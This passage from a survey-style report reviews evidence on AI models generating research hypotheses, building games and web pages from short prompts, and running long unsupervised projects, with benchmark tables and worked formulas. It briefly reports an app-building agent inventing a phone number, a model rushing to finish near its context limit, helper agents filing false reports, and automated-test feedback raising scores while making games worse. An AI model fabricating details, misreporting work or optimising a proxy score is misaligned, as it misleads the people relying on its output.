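The AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.65 points behind. The 0.65-point deficit is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but doesn't establish that they were worse. A likely reason is that a proposal can leave out practical difficulties that someone has to solve once the work begins.

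Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, and Gusev and Bernal Neira warn in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that a weakness found in one model may not hold for later ones. A related experiment used newer models but included no human ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for improving AI training and wrote the code to test them. The code for many of the ideas ran successfully, and the best ideas beat the existing solutions. This is good evidence about the quality of the best idea in 50, but weaker evidence about the quality of a typical one.

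### Proposals compared with the following year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged models' research proposals against what researchers did next. They gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and asked for proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026.

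An LLM judge compared summaries of the proposals and the human papers on five points, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. It counted a point in a human paper as covered if any of the five most similar proposals agreed with it. The baseline was how often the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that baseline for cited literature and 18% for ideas.

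The agents found the right problems far more often than the right approaches, a distinction that *TastyBench* compares to choosing which mountain to climb versus how to climb it. For example, a 2026 paper addressed a delay in language models that contain many specialized parts, called experts, which take time to load into memory. The paper's approach was to retrain the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. In one AI proposal, an agent identified the same problem but left the model unchanged and added software to predict which experts it would need. A second proposal matched the paper's approach, but such matches were rare.

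The match rate is a poor guide to quality. A proposal that matches no human paper could be an excellent idea that everyone missed, and the model with the most matching ideas, Llama 4 Scout, got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. The team had 11 reviewers assess 192 documents, half of them AI proposals, without telling them which were which. The proposals scored 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the human papers scored 71. The gap was 15 points for proposals that matched a human paper and 26 for those that didn't, so the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that everyone had missed.

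This comparison favors people because the researchers had already run the experiments in their published papers, and many of their failed ideas would never have become papers. Reviewers also labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so the review was only partly blind. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of December 2026.

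### Five papers on questions an agent chose

Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University tested a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on complete research projects. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an agent chose a question, did the research on a laptop and wrote a paper, without research advice from people. Fujimura reported all five final runs rather than only the best one.

The instructions were about 7,300 words long, so this was not a short-prompt test, but they named no topic. They only suggested looking for societal problems that the agent could study with open data. A further set of instructions described how to find a question:

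1. Write down the first three ideas that come to mind, and give them no more than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. List at least six computing technologies that became possible around 2024 or later. Look for decisions in other fields that people couldn't make without them, and write at least 12 questions.
3. Revise or drop questions that don't need the technology, repeat earlier work, have answers that follow from definitions, or lack public data for checking the answer. Drop questions if the technology is unavailable or the answer wouldn't affect any decision.
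4. Search for earlier work on the top five, run small trials for the top three, and score every question.
5. Get one critique of the top five from another model, GPT-6 Astra.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The five runs produced 77 candidates and these five papers. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each scored every paper twice on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives each reviewer's average scores, with Gemini 4 Argon's first.

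| Question | Answer in the paper | Novelty | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can corrected satellite data detect one-year changes in tree cover? | The corrections gave no consistent improvement | 3.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Do published forecasts show how likely several places are to pass a temperature threshold together? | Only within wide bounds, unless forecasters publish more | 3.0 / 2.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
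| Does revisiting the same places improve estimates of change in Swiss crop diversity? | Yes, but predicting no change was more accurate still | 3.0 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| Which training points help a map find small wetlands? | A new method found more, but the gain didn't carry over reliably to other areas | 3.0 / 2.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| Does satellite data help match wetlands with similar water patterns? | The agent could not establish a benefit | 3.0 / 3.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |

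The papers scored better on correctness, with averages of 4.4 and 3.8. But 19 of the 20 reviews described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. No human expert has graded the papers, and nobody has checked these AI scores against human decisions.

The questions were also similar. Although the runs could not see one another, all five considered AlphaEarth, a collection of numerical summaries of satellite images, and four of the final papers used it. The procedure may partly explain this, because few recent technologies come with both public outputs and public data for checking them. Astra's critique improved the comparisons or measurements in every run but never changed which question the agent chose.

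A single sentence in the prompt seems to have had more influence. In earlier trials with the field set to computer science, the agent chose topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one trial, seven of its 15 candidates were about storage, compression and similar limits, which the instructions had imposed on the agent. Fujimura then removed the field and added the hint about societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about society. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that people can still determine much of the research agenda with one sentence.

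### Nine hundred agents and few new concepts

*A Society of AI Scientists* tested whether a large community of agents would produce more original work. Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 others released the preprint on November 19 (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*). For 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Thirty-five human laboratories ran the agents and supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). The agents chose their hypotheses within those topics.

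The researchers compared 202 of the studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the texts on a 10-point scale without author information. The agents' work scored 2.01 points higher for rigor and 2.08 higher for matching claims to evidence, while the human work scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

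Small differences like the one in novelty are weak evidence, because the same project found that judges reading only text were unreliable. All 21 judge setups it tested failed a simple check with word-scrambled text.

A second comparison, between 125 agent studies and 166 human papers accepted by major conferences, found a much larger gap. It covered continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing old skills. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. While 76% of the human papers presented a solution that beat the best existing method, only 11% of the agent studies did. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

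Conferences prefer papers with new methods that work, while the agent community came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones. Some of the gap therefore comes from what each group rewarded. A fairer comparison would include rejected human papers.

Only 22.6% of all the agent studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This could mean that the agents guessed badly or that they reported failures honestly. Published human studies aren't a fair comparison, because many failed studies are never published.

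Models seldom hypothesize that something will make no difference, though agents may find this result quite often. Bao and colleagues found that human authors proposed such hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, and that every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. These hypotheses can be valuable when most of a field expects an effect. Journals publish few of them, which may be one reason models rarely produce them.

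### Better papers in crowded fields

If models depend on familiar patterns in published work, their papers should be better on well-studied subjects. Zampa tested this with the Project APE economics papers. A language model turned each paper's abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects lay close together. It did the same for about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. Zampa then measured how crowded the area around each paper was:

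density = average of e^((similarity − 1) / τ) over the 100 nearest abstracts

τ sets how quickly an abstract's weight falls as its similarity drops below 1, the closest possible match. With τ at 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.95 has a weight of 0.61, and one with a similarity of 0.80 has a weight of 0.14. A paper with many close matches therefore gets a high density.

Among the AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in density went with a tournament rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). That difference would give a paper about a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one from a less dense area. The effect is small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human and AI papers.

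For human papers, the estimate was 11 points, but with only 41 papers, the confidence interval ran from −34 to 56. Based on the Elo results alone, the effect could therefore be the same in both groups. On the project's more cautious score, however, the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The AI judge could also have preferred familiar subjects, though it should then have favored familiar human papers too. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive.

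Feasibility seems to be an easier standard for models to meet. Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, built a system that proposes research questions from a local database. Su reports that it produced 79 questions in 14 runs, and that 87% of them met three basic conditions: the variables existed, the research design suited the structure of the data, and the statistical method was workable. Zhu said the questions passed "in form". The conditions didn't cover whether a question was new or worth answering.

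### Ideas that worked in the laboratory

The strongest evidence for AI hypotheses comes from experiments. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that proposes, criticizes and ranks hypotheses for research goals set by scientists. For acute myeloid leukemia, it suggested existing drugs that inhibited tumor cells in laboratory tests. It proposed treatment targets for liver fibrosis that showed promise in miniature liver tissue grown from human cells. It also proposed a mechanism of gene transfer in bacteria that researchers at Imperial College London had discovered but not yet published.

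These results concern whether the hypotheses were true, which expert ratings can't establish. They show that models can produce ideas worth testing in a laboratory. They don't provide a success rate, because scientists set the goals and decided which hypotheses to test. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but evidence for the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

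A low success rate may be acceptable when researchers can test many candidates together. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* describes a team of agents called the Virtual Lab, which designed dozens of molecules meant to attach to the virus that causes COVID-19. Two showed particular promise against new strains in laboratory tests.

A model's idea has also succeeded outside biology. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) announced a conference with AI systems as the main authors and reviewers, and one of the winning papers developed an idea from ChatGPT. That is an achievement for a 2025 model, but a win doesn't show how many other ideas failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that, for another paper at the conference, agents tried four research ideas and three failed during implementation or evaluation.

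### Generating ideas or selecting them

A model may propose a dull hypothesis because it generated nothing better, or because it generated a better one and failed to select it. The remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a model writes 200 distinct ideas, of which ten are excellent. A filter that keeps 80% of the excellent ideas and 20% of the others leaves eight excellent ideas among 46, which raises their share from 5% to 17%. A better filter would raise it further, but no filter can help if none of the 200 ideas is excellent.

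Several results suggest that models are weak at choosing among hypotheses. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this directly with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 points, so it may have done little better than chance.

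Older models also judged hypotheses badly. Bao and colleagues found that LLM judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale and rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' hypotheses. Training may fix this, because a small model trained on the scientists' ratings identified the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. For comparison, pairs of conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

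In mathematics, good ideas can be selected reliably. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a run from August 2026 in which an unreleased Claude model generated more than 600 initial ideas about the Riemann hypothesis. It then proved that over 66% of the zeros in question lie on the predicted line, up from about 42%. Most of the ideas could be useless without harming the result, because a failed proof usually takes much less work to reject than a failed biology experiment.

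But better selection alone would not close the gap in Zhong and colleagues' study. Their measure gave the agents credit if any of the closest proposals matched a human paper, so the agents never had to pick the best one. When the team generated up to 17 times as many proposals, the match rate rose only slightly and leveled off far below the human level. This suggests that the agents are weak at generating ideas, at least for the concrete approaches that researchers go on to use. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise found that models mostly propose combinations of existing work, while human ideas cover a wider range.

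Models may have become better at generating hypotheses in some respects. Bao and colleagues found that models which reason before answering produced hypotheses as diverse as those of human authors, unlike models that answer directly. More diverse hypotheses aren't necessarily better, but they give a good selector more to choose from.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the source of the ideas and the method of selection independently. Researchers and a current frontier model would each write a large pool of ideas on the same topics. Experts and the model would each choose the same number of ideas from each pool, and an equal number would be drawn at random. Other researchers would carry out the selected ideas without knowing where they came from, and blind reviewers would score the finished work.

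If the experts' picks from the AI pool did as well as their picks from the human pool, but the model's own picks did worse, the model's main weakness would be in selecting hypotheses. If the AI pool did worse even when experts chose from it, the weakness would be in generating them. The lottery would show the average quality of each pool and how much each selector improved on it. Si and colleagues used one part of this design in 2024. Si picked ideas from the model's pool by hand, but reviewers scored those picks only as proposals.

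The full experiment would be expensive because, with 50 ideas in each of the six groups, it would require up to 300 research projects. Agents could carry them out much more cheaply in fields where a program can score the result, but an idea might then fail because the agent executed it badly.

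## Games, simulations and web pages built from one prompt

Anyone can try out a game or a web page within a minute, while testing a hypothesis may take researchers months. In April 2026, Mollick used a small interactive program to compare a year's worth of models, from OpenAI's o3 to the new GPT-5.5 Pro. The comparison included Kimi K2.6, which was the best open-weight model at the time.

Mollick asked each model for a "procedurally generated 3D simulation" of a harbor town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD that looked beautiful and gave the user some control. In procedural generation, a program builds the town from rules, so nobody has to design each house. According to One Useful Thing, most of the models replaced old buildings with new ones as the years passed, and only GPT-5.5 Pro modeled a town that evolved. It took 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

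The two approaches differ in what determines the next scene:

replacing buildings: town in a given year = buildings chosen for that year

modeling a town: town next year = rules applied to this year's town

In a program of the first kind, a fire in 1200 would leave no trace in 1300, because the date alone determines the buildings. In the second kind, the fire could clear land, drive people away and affect later building. Mollick doesn't explain why only one model took the second approach, or say how many attempts each model had. The prompt allows both approaches, and replacing buildings takes less work and can look just as good in a screenshot.

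### What the model has to invent

A request like this leaves almost the whole design to the model. It has to invent the rules of the simulation, such as where people settle, how trade affects the population, and what happens over nearly a thousand years of the future. It also has to choose data structures to store the town, perhaps a grid of land heights and a list of buildings with their positions, ages and uses. The program needs the ages to make old districts decay.

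The drawing code then turns this information into shapes, light and water many times a second. Finally, the model has to choose the controls, which can affect the rest of the program. For example, if a slider lets the user jump back to the year 500, the program must either load a saved copy of the town from that year or recalculate it from the beginning.

Mollick's prompts for Claude Fable 5 in June were vaguer still. One was "Balatro, but for the game of coin flips" (Balatro is a video game based on poker hands). Mollick found the result "quite fun". Fable 5 also made a game with a self-aware snake and another about descending into the depths. According to One Useful Thing, each of these games took an initial prompt and "a couple" of follow-ups, or about three prompts in total. Some follow-ups gave feedback, and others only encouragement, such as "make it better".

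Claude can't generate images, and it used no outside artwork, so it made every picture and 3D object with code. A program can build a coin from a flat cylinder, for example, and calculate how brightly each point should shine:

brightness = cosine of the angle between the light and the direction the surface faces

A point facing the light has a brightness of 1, and one turned 60 degrees away has a brightness of 0.5. Artwork of this kind needs very little storage. *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a scene that takes up 96 KB, though its prompt was 40 lines long.

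*Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes two attempts to make a fighting game for a nephew's birthday. The June version, made mostly with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a ready-made template, worked but wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. In November, Fable 5.2 produced a game with several levels that Toumbourou found a lot of fun. The nephew had already drawn five heroes and 12 villains and outlined a story, so the model started with much more than a one-sentence prompt.

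### Web pages written to answer a question

These examples show what is possible, but each relies on one person's opinion. For *Generative UI*, a Google study first released in November 2025, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) asked many raters to compare pages. Their system answers a question with an interactive web page instead of text. When one user wanted to teach a five-year-old arithmetic and binary numbers with creatures that play basketball, it built an app with four games, including one in which the child flips switches on an alien scoreboard to form binary numbers.

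The user's prompt is short, but the model also receives detailed instructions. An early version of these instructions had about 3,000 words on planning, design, tools and common errors. The model can also search the web and generate images, and other programs correct frequent mistakes in the finished page.

For the main comparison, the researchers drew 100 random prompts from a public chatbot site and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They also hired freelance web designers to build a page for each prompt. Two raters judged each pair of results:

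| Compared with | Preferred the generated page | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's page | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Formatted chatbot answer | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Top Google search result | 90.0% | 6.7% |

Raters had no preference in the remaining cases, so they judged the generated page at least as good as the designer's half the time. On a second set of 100 prompts, designers did somewhat better, winning 55.5% to 30.0%.

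The designers received $100 to $130 per page and usually spent three to five hours on each. They could use AI tools. The researchers refused to answer follow-up questions, so the designers, like the model, had to guess what the user wanted. This makes the study a reasonable comparison with quick freelance work, but not with a professional team that can consult its client. The model took a minute or two, but the raters never had to wait because the researchers had prepared the pages in advance.

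Newer models made far fewer errors. On the main set of prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced errors in 60% of its pages and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 29%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 produced none. The long instructions helped only a little. The ratings imply that people would prefer a page made with them about 58% of the time over one made with a shorter version, which told the model little more than how to obtain images and produce a valid page.

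### Public votes on anonymous pages

Two public sites run similar comparisons continuously. On Arena's web-development leaderboard, users request a page, see versions from two anonymous models, and vote for the better page. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters also see pages with errors, so a model's rating reflects both how well it designs pages and how often its code works. By June 19, Arena (2026) had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models.

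Anthropic's models led in the week of November 16 to 22. IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 1824 ± 16 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1819 ± 11, so the two are effectively tied. The next five models, including Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, scored between 1764 and 1772. Fable's 58-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra means voters should prefer its page about 58% of the time.

Design Arena has four models respond to the same prompt. Voters choose between two anonymous pairs, and the site then matches the winners with each other and the losers with each other to rank all four. Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, reproduces its combined ranking for November 20, which covers websites, games and other work by agents:

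| Model | Rating | Comparisons won | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1442 | 68.9% | 14.3 min | $2.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1395 | 67.2% | 34.0 min | $8.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1363 | 68.8% | 59.8 min | $13.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1360 | 50.0% | 21.4 min | $1.17 |
| Qwen4-Max | 1355 | 62.4% | 62.6 min | $1.87 |

The winner was the fastest of the five, so more time and money didn't reliably produce a better result. GPT-6.1 Sol has nearly the same rating as Fable 5.2 despite winning far fewer comparisons, probably because it faced stronger opponents.

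These sites collect many opinions on requests that people actually make, but a vote doesn't show whether the winning page looked better or worked better. Some scores don't come from people, because in July Arena introduced automatic ratings that it can use until enough votes arrive. Arena also has a commercial interest in its leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year and that every major lab uses the leaderboard.

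### Generated games compared with commercial ones

In the largest test of games built from a single prompt, people play the games before judging them. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,001 commercial games for *AAAWorld* (AAA is the industry's term for big-budget games) and used 135 of them in the main tests. Each prompt gives the model a type of game and a commercial example. The model must build an original 3D game that runs in a browser. It may "borrow only the core gameplay mechanics" and must invent the characters, levels, artwork and sound.

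The researchers selected 63 players from more than 1,000 volunteers. For each game, players read about the commercial original, watched a video of it, and then played the generated version without knowing which model had made it. They rated its overall quality from 0 to 100 relative to the original and graded its stability, playability, visuals and feedback (how clearly the game responds to the player's actions). In the main study, the researchers collected 11,794 usable ratings of 979 games, with at least ten per game.

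So many ratings are necessary because players disagree. The average rating of a game had a reliability of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the averages contained no random disagreement. The usual formula gives the reliability of a single player's rating, r:

0.73 = 12r / (1 + 11r), so r ≈ 0.18

One person's verdict, like Mollick's on the coin game, is therefore a poor guide to what other players will think.

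On a set of 15 games that Zhou and colleagues call the challenge tasks, five recent models got these average scores in the same harness, OpenCode:

| Model | Overall (of 100) | Playability (of 25) | Visuals (of 25) | Automated test (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 48.1 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 45.0 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 90.7 |
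| GPT-6 Astra | 41.9 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 38.2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 86.9 |

Scores below 50 mean a game is clearly worse than similar games, so even the best average is just below the next level, a recognizable game with clear gaps. Players judged one scene against what they would expect from a scene of that size, and a full game could contain hundreds, so a score of 48 doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 can make half a commercial game.

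The order of the top three models isn't settled, because their margins of error overlap. It also depends on the choice of games. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on the challenge tasks in all five harnesses the researchers tried, but GPT-6 Astra led by about 5.5 points on the other 120 games.

### Games that run but don't work properly

The strongest models now rarely produce a game that won't start. Only 31 of the 1,010 games in the main study failed the basic checks, and all 135 that GPT-6 Astra made in OpenCode passed. Weaker models still fail more often. For example, 30% of DeepSeek V4-Flash's games failed.

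Players found other problems when they ran the games. In a racing game by GPT-6 Astra, the left and right keys were reversed. A courtroom game lacked the repeated rounds of cross-examination that make the original interesting, and the model added them only after players commented.

*Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure with detailed specifications instead of short prompts. The researchers gave 14 models the rules of 15 small games, such as modified Snake and Tetris, and generated three versions of each. An LLM judge decided whether each game followed its specification, using evidence from running the programs and, when necessary, the code itself.

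The models scored an average of 81 out of 100 for including the right objects, but 46 for implementing the rules and 44 for goals and endings. For example, a game may show a snake and food but not end when the snake hits a wall. A separate judge gave the games 70 for appearance and 32 for showing changes in the game accurately and promptly.

Whether a program runs correctly is a poor guide to whether it follows the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 for running correctly and 58 for following the specification, while Qwen3.8 Max scored 73 on both. The test is harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the models wrote each file in a fixed order and couldn't run the game or fix errors. An agent that can play its own game may catch some errors.

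Boredom is harder to measure. The median session in *AAAWorld* lasted 73 seconds, long enough to notice reversed steering but maybe too short to discover that a game has nothing new after two minutes. Toumbourou's June version could have done quite well in such a short test.

### Why looks and playability need separate scores

*AAAWorld* shows how a single score hides the difference between games that look good and games that are fun to play. GPT-6.2 Astra got the highest marks for visuals on the challenge tasks but finished 1.5 points behind Fable 5.2 on playability. A developer would need to improve the controls and rules of Astra's games, and the artwork of Opus 5.5's.

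Astra's strong visuals may also help explain its lead over Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' ratings of interactive 3D scenes, since a scene doesn't need rules that stay interesting as a player learns them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* says that agents in this test, AA-3D, build each scene from a written brief. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was still first on November 10, 67 points ahead of Sonnet 5.5 and 69 ahead of Opus 5.5.

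Zhou and colleagues also estimated how much each grade contributed to a game's overall rating. One extra point for playability was associated with 1.74 more points overall, compared with 1.14 for visuals, 0.74 for feedback and 0.66 for stability. Playability was still the most important when one group of players gave the grades and another gave the overall ratings. Good visuals seldom made up for low playability. Attractive games with low playability scored slightly below the average for the same task, while plain games with high playability scored 1.4 points above it. The difference between these two kinds of games was small, at 1.6 points, but a game's lowest grade reduced its overall rating by more than that grade's effect on the average would suggest.

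Visual quality is also hard to grade with a rubric. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work in which designers often disagreed even when they followed the same high-level rubric, and suggests that fixed criteria don't suit such a subjective judgment. A single score for looks and rules would therefore mix a matter of taste with a fairly firm measurement.

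### How automated testers work and err

Many benchmarks test the games with a program instead of people. *AAAWorld* uses an agent running GPT-6 Astra that controls a web browser through a tool called Playwright. The agent opens the page, clicks the start button, presses keys, and observes what changes.

The agent first applies six basic checks, including whether the page loads, whether the screen shows anything, and whether play can begin. A game that fails any of these gets zero. Otherwise, the agent works through up to 41 items worth 100 points in total. It leaves out items that don't apply, such as touch controls in a keyboard game:

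score = 100 × points earned / points available for that game

Loading, drawing the scene and getting into the game account for 40 of the 100 points. Other points depend on whether the keys respond, the game keeps running for 10 to 30 seconds, and the player can restart it. No points depend on whether the game is enjoyable.

The 979 games averaged 85 points in the automated test and 40 from players. The rank correlation between the two scores, which compares how they order the games, was only 0.17, and it fell to 0.03 among games that scored at least 80 in the automated test. The test can therefore be used to remove broken games, but it is almost useless for choosing between working ones. Averages over many games can be more informative, since on the challenge tasks the automated test ranked the five models in nearly the same order as the players did.

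A tester can also misjudge a game because it plays badly. Zhou and colleagues had an open-weight Qwen model pick the better of two games when players clearly preferred one. It chose correctly 77% of the time when it saw images of people playing, but only 54% of the time when it had to play the games itself, compared with 50% for guessing. Cai and colleagues mention that changing the state of a running game directly can reduce this problem. For instance, a tester could set the number of lives to zero and check whether the game ends, without having to lose those lives by playing.

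After training on human ratings, a Qwen model that viewed images of human play missed the players' scores by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 24.8 for GPT-6 Astra without that training. But the two models ranked the games about equally well, both with correlations of 0.38. The trained model had mostly learned how generously players score, which helps in setting a pass mark but not in finding the best game.

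A poor tester can even make games worse if an agent uses its reports as feedback. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra revised its challenge games three times in two harnesses:

| Feedback to the model | Change in players' rating | Change in automated score |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test reports | −3.7 and −3.0 | +3.5 and +4.5 |
| Comments and scores from players | +5.2 and +4.9 | +3.6 and +2.3 |
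| Brief notes from game developers | +3.9 and +2.6 | +1.5 and +3.5 |
| The same general instructions for every game | +0.1 and −0.6 | +1.8 and +2.8 |

The automated reports raised the score they measured while making the games less enjoyable. Player feedback worked best, though some of the people who rated the final versions had also commented on earlier ones. Without their ratings, the advantage of player feedback over the automated reports fell from 8.9 to 3.7 points in one harness and from 7.9 to 5.0 in the other.

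The general instructions were to add features, test the game and polish it, and players noticed almost no improvement. Mollick's "make it better" was no more specific. Fable 5 may respond differently from GPT-6 Astra, but these results suggest that a follow-up prompt is more useful if it describes what happened when someone played the game.

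## Larger applications built over hours without supervision

A specific follow-up prompt also improved a much larger project. In June 2026, Mollick asked Claude Fable 5 for a map showing how far a person can travel from a city in a given time. The first such map, from 1881, showed journeys from London. Mollick had asked many earlier models for this kind of map, but none had made even a half-useful one, because it requires thousands of travel times and many small judgments.

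### A travel-time map from 2,200 flights

The request was five sentences long. Users had to be able to pick from several cities, and the map had to cover flights, trains, driving and walking, including the time spent getting to and from airports. The data had to be real but didn't need to be live. Fable 5 suggested copying the style of the 1881 map, and Mollick agreed.

According to One Useful Thing, Fable 5 then launched other agents to do the research. Mollick believes most of them ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet. The agents retrieved more than 2,200 flights, rail schedules including those of France's TGV and Japan's Shinkansen, and road speeds for each country from academic papers. Fable 5 wrote the program while they worked, and later launched more agents to check the code. The build took several hours.

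For a journey by air, a map like this has to add up several numbers:

travel time = trip to the airport + wait + flight + trip from the airport

One wrong flight can therefore distort the times for every place that travelers reach through that airport.

The finished map worked, but Mollick noticed that many remote places, such as Greenland, had only estimated times, although the request was for real data. He told Fable 5 to "actually get travel times to remote airports and locations", and it started groups of agents that did research and tested one another's results. They found, for example, how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific and how to get from Ottawa to Grise Fjord in the Canadian Arctic. Mollick asked for a few more changes, such as other ways of displaying the data. He was impressed with the result but doesn't report checking a sample of the times against an outside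 source.

### Nine and a half hours on research software

Mollick's research often depends on people judging things such as how innovative an idea is. Researchers compare ratings from several people to decide whether to trust the ratings. AI could do much of the rating, but checking its ratings against human judgment has been difficult and expensive. Mollick asked Fable 5 to solve this problem by writing a design document and then carrying it out. The document came to 19 pages.

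The model worked for nine and a half hours. The resulting program, which it named Concord, takes in several datasets, calibrates human and AI ratings against each other, and analyzes the results. Mollick says researchers had needed such software for years, but nobody could profit from building it.

He found some errors and omissions, a few of them due to the design he had asked for, and had the model correct them. He spent only an hour with the results and expects that a software engineer would find more bugs. He doesn't describe the errors, but mistakes in statistical software can be hard to see. Suppose two raters label ideas at random, each calling 90% of them "ordinary" and 10% "innovative". They will still agree often:

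0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82% of the time

A program that reported only this figure would make worthless ratings look reliable. It would run without errors, and only a user who knew to correct for chance agreement would notice the problem. An expert can show in an hour that Concord's main functions work, but that check is much weaker evidence that all of its statistics are right.

### An app that Apple approved

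In early 2026, an agent built an iPhone app that had to pass Apple's review before it could go on sale. This was the first experiment of CRUX, a project to test agents on long, real-world tasks. Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app because they mainly wanted to know whether the agent could handle everything around the code, such as publishing a privacy policy, preparing screenshots and filling in Apple's forms. The agent worked in OpenClaw on its own virtual Mac.

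People intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules or flaws in the setup. The team had to deal with a security prompt that Apple doesn't let software approve, log in to the developer account, restart OpenClaw after a crash, and give permission to publish. Only the fifth was avoidable, and it was needed because the agent had lost login details. The agent's other error was inventing a phone number, possibly because the team had told it that it was in a test.

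Only about $25 of the roughly $1,000 total went on building and submitting the app. The repeated checks for Apple's reply at first cost $35 an hour. The agent then started using helper agents and shorter notes for these checks, without any instruction to do so, and the cost fell to $3 an hour. Over the ten days of waiting, the two rates would have come to very different totals:

$35 × 240 hours = $8,400

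$3 × 240 hours = $720

Apple's reviewers approved the app without objections, although its sound switch doesn't work and a screenshot in its listing has obvious formatting errors. Their approval is evidence that the app met Apple's rules, which don't guarantee that every feature works. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the results, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way.

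### How an agent keeps track of hours of work

Hours of commands, web pages and error messages will overfill a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The harness can either condense the history or clear it and start a new agent with written notes. Anthropic's engineer found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a new agent because it rushed to finish when it estimated that its window was nearly full. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this.

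The notes have to contain everything the next agent needs. A conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) describes a typical set: a list of features that records which ones pass their tests, a progress file, a saved history of the code, and a script that starts the program. Without such notes, an agent starting in a new context window remembers nothing of the earlier work, according to a developer quoted by InfoQ (2026).

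Helper agents also save space in the main agent's context window. A helper can read a long timetable in its own window and return only the departure times. Several helpers can work at once, and they can run on cheaper models. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In 48% of the sessions with Claude Code, the agent gave at least one task to a helper.

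The disadvantage is that the main agent may never see the evidence behind a helper's answer. In the six-day research tests, the main agents caught all five of their helpers' false reports. But an agent that rechecked 2,200 flights itself would lose most of the benefit of delegating. If 1% of them were wrong, the map would contain 22 false flights.

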